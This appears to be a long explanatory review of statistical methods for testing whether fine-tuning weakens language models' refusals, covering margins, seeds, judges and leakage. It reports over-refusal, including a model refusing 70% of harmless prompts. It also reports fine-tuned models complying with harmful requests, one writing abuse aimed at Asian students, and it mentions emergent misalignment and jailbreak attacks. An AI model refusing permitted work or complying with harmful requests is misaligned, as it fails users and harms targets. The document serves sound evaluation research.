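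*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two approaches as rules for releasing an updated model. In one calculation, the update has lowered a score by 0.20, the largest acceptable drop is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless there is significant evidence of excessive harm would release it 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time. A noisier test would make the first rule easier to pass and the second harder, so a developer using the second rule has a reason to collect enough data.

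The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Someone who finds an upper limit of 2.3 points and then chooses a margin of 2.5 has fitted the standard to the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits derived from the data "exclusion bounds". They still show how large a change the test rules out, but not that a smaller change is acceptable.

The margin can't be determined by statistics. A 2-percentage-point rise might be tolerable for insults and unacceptable for help with weapons. It also matters more when the original rate is low, since a rise from 0.3% to 2.3% is nearly eightfold. If the developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly, it should compare each version with the original safety-trained model. Otherwise, several losses that are each within the margin could add up to a large one.

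Few authors in a related field seem to set margins. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compressing a model to use less memory had left its performance essentially unchanged, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. The claims concern general ability, but "compression did no damage" has the same logical form as "fine-tuning did no damage", and in both cases a small average difference can hide many changes. Across 1,707 comparisons, the share of questions on which the two models differed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. A developer should therefore report how many harmful requests the fine-tuned model newly helps with and how many it newly refuses, as well as the difference.

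Singh also gives a formula for planning a paired test. Applied to non-inferiority, with 80% power and no true change in compliance, it is:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / M²

Here d is the share of prompts on which the two models differ, and M is the margin. Singh uses the formula to test whether two models are equivalent in both directions, but it gives only about 60% power for that purpose, so such a test needs more prompts. The results in the table are rounded.

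| Share of prompts on which the models differ | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 140 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 4% | 280 | 620 | 2,480 |
| 10% | 690 | 1,550 | 6,190 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The number also grows if fine-tuning has slightly raised the true compliance rate. With a 2-point margin and a true rise of 1 point, only 1 point separates the rise from the margin, so the test needs about four times as many prompts as it would with no rise. These figures are rough when the models differ on only a handful of prompts, and exact or Bayesian methods are more reliable in that case.

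If the fine-tuned model refuses all of 300 independent prompts, its compliance rate is no more than about 1%, so it cannot have risen by more than about 1 point. That is still little evidence of safety if the prompts are as easy to refuse as AdvBench's.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have used the XSTest results to claim that o1 was no worse than Claude, if it had set a margin of 1 percentage point in advance. The results do not show that o1 over-refused less, but a one-sided 95% limit puts its correct-response rate at most about a quarter of a point below Claude's.

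### A margin for each category

An overall margin can hide a serious loss in one category of harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a model to pass a separate non-inferiority test in every group of examples, and return to the old model if it fails any of them. A model that is unacceptably worse in one group must still pass that group's test to be released, so testing more groups does not increase the chance of wrongly releasing it, and each test can keep the usual 5% threshold.

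When researchers search for significant harm across many categories, they usually demand stronger evidence in each one to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm easier to miss. In simulations with 32 groups of 512 examples each, a harmful model passed a rule that looked for significant harm 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. The harm was deliberately hard to detect because the model was only slightly over the limit in a single group, and larger losses would be easier to find.

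The stricter rule needs a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on a public set of handwritten digits, the rule kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to approve the new one. SORRY-Bench's ten prompts per category are far too few for a useful margin. A developer would have to either set margins for the benchmark's four broad groups or write many more prompts for the categories that matter most.

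### The case for small sets

Beyer and colleagues also set out the arguments for small test sets, the most obvious of which is that attacks can take a lot of compute. The attack for which Zou and colleagues built AdvBench needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt at its default settings. A university team may only have enough compute for 50 or 100 prompts, so requiring 1,000 would exclude it from the field.

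This argument is much weaker for an ordinary refusal test of a fine-tuned model, which needs only one answer per prompt from each version. Running 590 prompts through two small models takes little compute. Grading the 1,180 answers by hand would take about 20 hours at a minute each, but a developer can use an automated judge for most of them and check a sample. Writing several hundred varied prompts probably takes the most work, and other developers can reuse them.

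Small sets can also be enough when an effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed at very high rates. Similarly, 30 to 40 prompts per model would usually be enough to detect a rise in harmful responses like the one Qi and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca. A small set can therefore support the claim that fine-tuning damaged a model's refusals. The claim that fine-tuning left them intact is harder to support, because the author also has to rule out small losses.

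A small set of carefully chosen prompts can be more informative than a random set of the same size. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 selected questions can accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. But estimating a score is easier than detecting a small change in it, and Kotawala treats the two as separate problems. An error of 2 points hardly matters for an exam score of 70%, but it could hide most of a rise in compliance from 2% to 5%.

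Selecting a subset of prompts also depends on how earlier models answered. If nearly all of those models refused a certain kind of request, there is little reason to include it in a subset chosen to reproduce their scores. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals unevenly, so it might weaken refusals of those requests. Developers would need to check a selected subset on other fine-tuned models before relying on it.

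Beyer and colleagues also mention a broader defence, that machine learning has advanced quickly despite noisy tests. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly even though researchers criticised its standard measures. A field can correct its mistakes over many studies, but someone deciding whether to release one fine-tuned model has to rely on the tests of that model.

Like AdvBench, a small set still works well as an early screen, followed by a full test if the fine-tuned model passes. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small fixed set for quick trials and a full set for an author's main claims. They see a risk that researchers will start to accept results from the small set as sufficient, and they want reviewers to insist on the full set.

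## Fine-tuned models whose results change with the seed and the benchmark

A confidence interval from a refusal test usually describes one finished model. It accounts for random variation in the benchmark's prompts, but not in the training. Repeating the fine-tuning with another seed would produce a slightly different model with a different score. Two linked studies from the National Research Council of Canada measured how much safety scores change when a researcher repeats the training, changes the benchmark or changes the judge.

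### Five runs of one recipe

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Databricks' Dolly. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. The team trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes over the data. After each epoch, they gave the model SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and graded its answers with the benchmark's own judge.

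Fine-tuning substantially raised the compliance rate for every combination of model and data, so a single run would have been enough to show that these recipes damaged refusals, but much less reliable for measuring how much. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the prompts under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 prompts.

Suppose two developers followed the same recipe, and one got the lower result and the other the higher. Their 95% Wilson intervals would be about 69% to 77% and 78% to 85%, which do not overlap, and an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.001. The two models probably do differ, but a reader would be wrong to treat the gap as evidence that one recipe is safer than another.

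This is the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues report, between the extremes of five runs, so most pairs of runs would be closer. Other models may also vary less between seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on three recipes for the larger Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, while over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 points. Two seeds are too few to show the full spread, but the result suggests that a model can be stable across seeds on one measure but not on another.

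Whether an effect appears at all can depend on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals, but a researcher with one run of one model could have reported either that it occurred or that it didn't.

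Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the mechanics of fine-tuning caused the increase in compliance. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both collections and then trained it on its own answers. Compliance rose far less than it had after training on the human-written answers, and it fell after one epoch on the Dolly questions. The content of the human-written answers therefore seems to cause most of the increase.

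The study covers only two small open models, in English, with one learning rate. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the results would apply less directly to a safety-trained chat model. The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the fine-tuned versions complied less often on average than the original, with large differences between runs. OpenAI checks fine-tuned models before customers can use them, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the training from those of the company's safeguards.

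### What an interval over prompts leaves out

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance in a test score. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose a model always refuses 360 of 400 prompts and has a 50% chance of helping with each of the other 40. Its underlying compliance rate is 5%. The prediction variance for one answer is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, because the model's response can vary on only a tenth of the prompts. The data variance is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.0225, which brings the total variance to 0.0475.

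Repeating this test many times on the same 400 prompts would give scores with a standard deviation of √(0.025/400), or about 0.8 points. The standard error for a fresh set of 400 prompts is √(0.0475/400), or about 1.1 points. Repeating the test understates the uncertainty because the prompts never change. If the model always gave the same answers, the scores would be identical, and a tester might conclude that the result was exact.

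An ordinary confidence interval over prompts, with one answer to each, includes noise from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. It leaves out variation between training runs, because every answer comes from the same model. Wang counts the training seed as another source of noise, which a researcher can measure only by training the model again.

Write T for the variance between training runs, P for the variance between prompts and A for the variance between answers to the same prompt. If a researcher trains R models and collects K answers from each to N prompts, the variance of the average score is roughly:

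T/R + P/N + A/(RNK)

This simplified version does not account for the possibility that a run may do unusually badly on particular prompts. Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but does not change T/R. With a single run, all of T remains no matter how many prompts are used.

The five Llama-3.2-1B runs on Dolly span 9 points. Five values from a bell curve typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 4 points. The table uses that figure with a compliance rate near 78% and, for simplicity, attributes all other variation to the prompts.

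| Training runs | Prompts | 95% margin from prompts alone | 95% margin with training variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | ±3.9 points | ±8.8 points |
| 1 | 4,400 | ±1.2 points | ±7.9 points |
| 5 | 440 | ±3.9 points | ±5.2 points |
| 5 | 4,400 | ±1.2 points | ±3.7 points |

Four extra training runs help much more here than 3,960 extra prompts. These figures are rough and come from the least stable recipe in the study. For a recipe that varies little between runs, the extra prompts could help more. A researcher can't know which case applies without training more than once.

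### When to count runs and when to count prompts

The unit of replication, meaning what a researcher would have to repeat to check a claim, depends on what the claim is about. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a particular trained model from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, because most research on it had relied on a single released copy. Conclusions from that research applied to the released copy but might not hold for the training procedure.

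The sample size for the claim "this fine-tuning method preserves refusals" is the number of training runs, so one fine-tuned model is a sample of one however many prompts the benchmark has. The claim "the model we are releasing refuses requests of this kind" is about a single model, so its sample size is the number of prompts, and results from other seeds do not matter. A developer who trains five versions and releases one should support this second claim with the released version's score, because an average over all five would include models that nobody will use. If the developer later retrains with a new seed, the old result does not cover the new model.

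Sellam and colleagues offer a method for claims about a procedure, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. With five fine-tuned models and 440 prompts, a researcher would:

- draw five models at random from the five, allowing repeats;
- draw 440 prompts at random from the 440, also allowing repeats;
- calculate the average score for that selection;
- repeat these steps thousands of times and take the interval that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

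The interval reflects variation in both the models and the prompts, because both change from draw to draw. In a comparison with the original model, that model stays fixed while the fine-tuned models vary. Resampling only five runs understates the training part of the standard error by about a tenth.

Comparing two fine-tuning methods takes more runs, because both have variation of their own. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the usual formula for 80% power gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a 5-point difference:

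2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 5² ≈ 10

Few studies of fine-tuning train 20 models for one comparison. Fraser and colleagues accept that cost is a serious obstacle and ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one. Single runs of several models show whether an effect appears in more than one model, but not whether the ranking of two methods on any one model was luck. A paper whose main claim is "our method is safer" therefore probably needs the repeated runs more.

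Results also vary with the initial training run, before any fine-tuning. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with 1 billion parameters. They attributed 32% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts to the initial training run and 19% to the seed of the later training stages, so testing one model gives evidence about only one run.

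### One model, several answers

A finished model can also answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. At a temperature setting of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher settings it picks other words more often. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench five times at a temperature of 0.7 on the original models and on one fine-tuned version of each. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning may have moved more prompts from near-certain refusal towards an even chance of refusal. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model criticised the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

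Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the fine-tuned Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. The ranges for the five Llama seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who ran each setting once could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting users can choose.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how reliably a single answer shows the way a model responds to a harmful request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full help. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen answer matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. The table shows how agreement changed with the temperature and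 the number of answers. The single-temperature columns use the majority label of five answers instead of 20.

| Answers per prompt | All temperatures | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Larsen concludes that testing with one answer per prompt is unreliable, and recommends three for 95% agreement across temperatures and ten or more for decisions about deployment. But one answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model helps on average. If 7.5% of prompts are mislabeled, the compliance rate is off by less than 7.5 points, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

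A majority label can be more misleading than a single answer. If a model had a 40% chance of helping with each of 100 requests, taking the majority of many answers would label nearly every request as refused, and the compliance rate would appear close to zero. Using one answer per request would give a rate of about 40%, which is what users would experience. A developer with several answers per prompt should therefore average them instead of taking a vote. A user who tried the same request five times would get help at least once 92% of the time.

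Collecting several answers to each prompt matters most when a developer wants to know which prompts get a different response after fine-tuning. Random switches between refusing and helping look like effects of the training, and they increase the number of prompts a paired test needs. A simple check is to run the original model twice on the same prompts, because fine-tuning cannot cause any differences between those two runs.

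Setting the temperature to 0 reduces label changes between seeds but does not eliminate them. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still received different labels across five seeds. Small rounding differences on the graphics chips probably changed some of the answers. The judge also made errors. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer with all five seeds, but the judge labelled those identical answers differently for nine of the prompts.

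Much of the instability in Larsen's study comes from copyright requests. The study counts a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. By that rule, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright requests also behaved unlike the rest of HarmBench in the audit by Stewart and colleagues. A benchmark without them would probably give steadier results than the 92.5% suggests. Larsen's study also has no large models or human grades, and its text-matching step kept 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, so most of the near-duplicates remain.

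### Safer on one benchmark, less safe on another

The other study from the National Research Council, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, varied the test as well as the training. The team took two of Meta's chat models (Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two from Alibaba's Qwen-3 series (the 4B and 8B versions), and fine-tuned each on five harmless data sets:

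- Alpaca, the general instructions used in the earlier study;
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems with worked solutions;
- Science10k, science questions with reasoning;
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers;
- BoolQ, reading questions with true-or-false answers.

They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, in four settings that differed in how many weights it added and where. They did 80 training runs in total, each five epochs long. The 1,840 test prompts included 440 from SORRY-Bench, 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and 700 from the standard evaluation set of BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and graded answers. The other 500, called BeaverTails-Intent, were also BeaverTails prompts, from a pool that GPT-4o selected by labelling the intent behind each request as innocuous, ambiguous or harmful. The main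 judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

The clearest disagreement between benchmark results was for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K. Its final rate of harmful answers was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, so fine-tuning seemed to have made the model safer by the first benchmark and less safe by the second. The two comparisons used the same models and judge, and differed only in their prompts.

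A developer who used only one of these sets could have published either conclusion in good faith, depending on the set. A pooled score would not resolve the disagreement, because BeaverTails supplies 65% of the prompts and would dominate the score. It is more defensible to report results for each benchmark separately and limit the safety claim to what they agree on.

It is less clear why the two sets disagree. Training on mathematics may have affected them differently, since SORRY-Bench devotes nearly half its prompts to disputed topics such as legal advice, while BeaverTails-Intent contains only requests that GPT-4o labelled as harmful in intent. GPT-4o's labels matched a manual check on only 78 of 100 prompts. Chance could also explain part of the gap. The original model gave harmful answers to only 5.1% of all 1,840 prompts, and a rate of that size on 440 prompts has a confidence interval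 of roughly 3% to 8%. The team averaged its results over the four LoRA settings but does not report repeated seeds, so it is unclear whether another run would show the same reversal.

Benchmarks can also show the same model's safety falling by different amounts. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. Its refusal rate fell by 29.5 points on HarmBench but by only 14.5 points on AdvBench, whose blunt requests are easier to recognise.

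Seth and colleagues' other case is a model for judging credit applications. After fine-tuning, its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. Its refusals of prompts that invited unfair lending decisions "collapsed" to zero, but it had refused only 8.3% of them before. All the published rates for this test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it had 24 prompts and that refusals fell from two to none. The rise in answers that cited traits such as sex or religion, apparently from 16 of 24 to 23 of 24, is stronger evidence. The researchers work for Lexsi Labs, which makes the repair tool presented in the paper. Even so, the case supports testing a specialised model on harms from its own field, because a general benchmark may contain hardly any.

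### One-letter answers marked as harmful

Some of the largest changes in the rate of harmful answers in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues were not changes in safety. Llama Guard marked the original Qwen-3-4B's answers to 27.01% of the 1,840 prompts as harmful. After fine-tuning on ARC, the rate for the version with the best ARC accuracy was 48.74%, an increase of about 400 prompts. For Qwen-3-8B, the rate rose from 6.80% to 35.76%. Taken at face value, these results would mean that fine-tuning on ARC's school science questions made the models less safe than fine-tuning on any of the other training data.

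The team read the answers and found that many were a single character, because training on ARC had taught the models to answer everything with one letter, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Similarly, after training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for a guide to destroying murder evidence with "FALSE", which Llama Guard also marked as unsafe.

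Vishnubhotla and colleagues think the judge failed because one-letter answers look nothing like its training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found that safety judges perform worse when the answers come from unfamiliar models or follow a jailbreak. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different model families gave very similar results for over-refusal but substantially different ones for harmful compliance.

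Another grading rule could have produced the opposite error. Under SORRY-Bench's rule for nonsense, a model that answered every request with "C" would get a perfect score, so the same useless answers could make fine-tuning look disastrous or harmless, depending on the judge. Large improvements need the same scrutiny. After training on BoolQ, Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.01% to 5.18%, and readers would need to see the answers to know how much of the fall came from better judgement and how much from one-word replies.

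Short answers are not always harmless, either. One test prompt asks whether women are clever enough for senior jobs, and a plain "No" would be a failure. A judge has to consider the answer together with the question, because a rule that counts every short answer as safe would miss such cases.

The earlier study by Fraser and colleagues may have a milder form of the problem. In one example, a user asks for insults to use against a relative at dinner, and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B replies with a vague remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance. A separate toxicity scorer gave the reply 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for Mistral's list of insults. If the judge made this mistake often, the compliance rates of 73% and 82% include some answers that did not provide what the user asked for.

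### A capability goal, a coherence check and matching prompts

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers run these tests. They want researchers to fine-tune towards a stated goal, such as accuracy on GSM8K, and to choose the training settings by how well the model reaches it. Many studies instead use a learning rate and a number of epochs without showing that the resulting model performs its task well. A developer would not release such a model, so its refusal rate has little practical meaning.

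The goal affects the conclusion because safety changes during training. In their experiments, harmful answers generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would have reported more damage than most users of the finished model would encounter. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found a much larger loss after training on only 100 Alpaca examples, which raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 59.6% in a Llama 3 model that had received extra safety training. That experiment updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, so training length is not the only difference. Fraser and colleagues found no recovery in later epochs, but they measured compliance, while the later study mainly measured harmfulness. For the smallest Llama model, these measures can move in opposite directions.

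Setting a capability goal also helps identify safety methods that work by undoing the fine-tuning. SafeLoRA adjusts the new weights after fine-tuning to bring them back towards the model's safety training. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with harmful answers measured over all 1,840 prompts.

| Version | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
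| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

A paper that reported only harmful answers would favour the last row, but that version has lost most of what it learned from the mathematics problems. The most accurate SafeLoRA version kept nearly all of the gain and still had fewer harmful answers than the original. The technique did not always do so well. For Qwen-3-8B on Science10k, ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 5.7% of prompts, and the most accurate SafeLoRA version to 9.7%. (The team picked the safest versions by their scores on the test prompts themselves, which tends to flatter them.)

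The proposed check on coherence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a reference model. If the reference model gives the T words or word-pieces of an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T)

The team used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the models' answers. An answer has a perplexity of 20 if GPT-2 gives each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 20, and garbled text scores much higher. The fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B models whose answers had higher perplexity also tended to have higher rates of answers that the judge labeled harmful. High perplexity is a reason to read the answers before trusting the judge's labels.

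Low perplexity is less reassuring, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When asked about stealing drugs from a hospital cabinet, the medical model that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements. This answer neither helped nor refused, but it would probably have low perplexity. A judge with more categories could catch such answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge separate labels for gibberish, for gibberish mixed with harmful content, and for answers that avoid helping but never clearly refuse. Reporting the share of incoherent answers separately keeps them out of both the refusal rate and the compliance rate.

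The last proposal is to write the test prompts in the format the model will meet in use. For a model that answers multiple-choice questions, a tester could turn each harmful request into a question with several options. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that this format can elicit harmful answers from models that refuse ordinary requests, so it may reveal real weaknesses as well as remove false ones. If one of four options gives harmful information and none allows the model to decline, a model that guesses will choose the harmful one a quarter of the time, so the tester has to compare the result with that baseline. The test should also keep ordinary requests if users can type whatever they like.

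The team did not test this reformatting. The rest of their evidence comes from four models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested only in English and fine-tuned only with LoRA. They also acknowledge that perplexity is a limited measure of coherence and that their accuracy figures may be too low where a model answered correctly in an unexpected form.

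## Held-out prompts, leaked data and hidden test sets

A model can learn to refuse the prompts in a test without learning to refuse harmful requests in general. The value of a good score therefore depends on how much the test prompts differ from anything used to develop the model. In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers at Multiverse Computing trained a model to refuse one kind of request, then tested it on prompts progressively less like the training data.

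### Refusing political persuasion

The team wanted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, while still answering factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts by working down from subtopics to individual requests in the voices of different personas. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself, with an added instruction to refuse, and a judge model, WildGuard, rejected any answer that was not a refusal. A single attempt produced no refusal for about a fifth of the prompts, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%.

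After training, the team tested the model on five groups of prompts:

- 6,000 harmful political prompts from the same version of the generator as the training prompts;
- 1,540 harmful political prompts from an earlier version, which did not control prompt length;
- 1,539 pairs built from those earlier prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject;
- 2,915 prompts from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, three public benchmarks of general harm;
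- the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

The table gives results after 12 epochs, averaged over two seeds. The fifth column is the average rate of unsafe answers on the three public benchmarks.

| Training data | Political prompts refused, of 6,000 | Harmful half of pairs refused | Harmless half of pairs refused | Unsafe answers, public benchmarks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
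| None (original model) | 9.5% | not reported | not reported | 26.3% | 2% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts | 76.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3% |
| Refusals, general harmless prompts and harmless halves of pairs | 74.8% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9% |

The second row looks like a remarkable success on the public benchmarks. The model had trained only on refusals about politics, yet it gave almost no unsafe answers about weapons, fraud or anything else. But it also refused 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In the version that also trained on general harmless prompts, over-refusal was only 3%, and the unsafe rate was 20.6%, not far below the original model's. Most of the apparent transfer to new harms was probably a general habit of refusing, and the team acknowledges that it cannot separate the two. (The versions differ in a few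 other details of their training data, so small gaps between rows mean little.)

In a better-matched comparison, adding the harmless halves of training pairs cut refusals of harmless test prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The team thinks the pairs improved the model's judgement near the political boundary. But one generator produced both the training and the test pairs, so the model may instead have learned patterns in that generator's output. In both pairs printed in the paper, for example, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command. Testing on pairs from another source would help show which explanation is right.

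It is also unclear how new the 1,540 earlier prompts were. The main text describes their subtopics as different, but an appendix lists length control as the only known difference. The team stored training and test prompts separately but had not completed a full check for near-duplicates between the two sets.

### A ladder of independence

These test sets can be roughly ranked from those with prompts very similar to the training data to those with very different prompts. A good result at each level supports a different claim.

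| Rung | What is new in the test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, from the same source | The model refuses other requests that this source would produce |
| 2 | Wording | It recognises the same harms in the other phrasings tested |
| 3 | Harm categories | Its refusals extend to the tested harms that training left out |
| 4 | Source | The result does not depend on one author's or generator's habits |
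| 5 | Format or language | Its refusals hold in the conversations or languages tested |

The 6,000 political prompts belong on rung 1, and the 1,540 earlier ones are only slightly higher. The public benchmarks reach both rung 3 and rung 4, because other people wrote them and they cover other harms. All the tests were single-turn, so the study cannot support a claim about long conversations.

A test can be high on the ladder in one respect and low in another. For example, a French translation of a training prompt changes the language but repeats the request. A reviewer should therefore check what changed between training and test instead of relying on a label such as "out of distribution", which *Safety for Whom?* applies to its pairs. Each rung also needs its own harmless prompts. Without XSTest, the near-perfect result on the public benchmarks would have looked like evidence for rung 3.

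The ladder's importance depends on the fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model only on mathematics problems, no refusal benchmark resembles the new data, and the main worry is what the original model was trained on. The ladder becomes essential when the developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals, because test prompts that resemble those examples will make the repair look more effective than it is.

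### Why a random split of near-duplicates supports little

The easiest way to hold out prompts is to set aside a random fifth of a data set and train on the rest. If the set contains near-duplicates, many test prompts will have a close relative in the training data. Suppose a test prompt belongs to a group of m near-duplicates. Each of its m − 1 relatives has about an 80% chance of landing in the training data, so the chance that at least one does is:

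1 − 0.2^(m − 1)

If 80% of prompts are randomly assigned to training, a test prompt from a group of two near-duplicates has an 80% chance of having a near-duplicate in the training data. The chance is 96% for a group of three and 99.8% for a group of five. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts have a near-duplicate, at a similarity of 0.95. Splitting AdvBench this way would therefore leave at least 36% of the test prompts with a near-duplicate in the training data.

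The effect on a score can be large. Suppose that safety training leaves a model refusing 99% of requests that resemble its training prompts and 70% of those that do not. If 80% of the test prompts have a relative in training, the measured refusal rate is:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 ≈ 0.93

The developer would report 93%, although the model refuses only 70% of unfamiliar requests. Adding more prompts from the same set would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the developer first groups the near-duplicates and puts each whole group on one side of the split, the test becomes a fair example of rung 1. Holding out whole categories would bring it to rung 3.

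### Leakage without copied prompts

Beyer and colleagues argue that a model will appear more robust than it is if it is trained for robustness on one data set and tested on the same set or a similar one. The training data then contains patterns from the test data, even if it contains none of the test prompts.

An example from Beyer and colleagues concerns the attack for which Zou and colleagues built AdvBench. The attack tries to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase, and in HarmBench nearly all of these phrases start with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library, and measured the probability each model assigned to an answer that began this way. Several models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because their training data had used similar phrases. An attack that aims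 for the phrase would be less effective against such a model, even if the model would comply using different wording.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured the probability of a phrase rather than the rate of harmful answers. R2D2, a model trained against the same attack, gives some further support. It is also fairly resistant to other attacks that aim for the set phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

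Something similar can happen with over-refusal. The team behind *Safety for Whom?* also built a training set of 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, divided into 18 types. Ten of those types, such as homonyms, figurative language and safe targets, match the ten types in XSTest almost name for name, and they supply about three quarters of the prompts. Adding this set to the training sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. The improvement is good evidence about XSTest's kinds of prompts and weaker evidence about other harmless requests. (None of the versions in the table above used this set.)

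A drop in performance on new prompts is a common sign of leakage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe was right on 91% of 1,300 public prompts but only 34% of 145 new ones. New prompts may simply be harder, however. A developer with a fine-tuned model can allow for this by testing the original model on both sets. In this invented example, the developer has added safety examples to the fine-tuning data:

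| Model | Compliance on public prompts | Compliance on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned | 1% | 9% |

The original model's gap of 4 points suggests that the new prompts are harder, though leakage could explain some of it if the original model's makers trained on the public prompts. The fine-tuned model's gap is 8 points. On the public prompts, fine-tuning seems to have lowered compliance by 1 point, while on the new ones it raised compliance by 3. The extra 4 points are a sign that the public set makes the fine-tuned model look safer than it is, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance.

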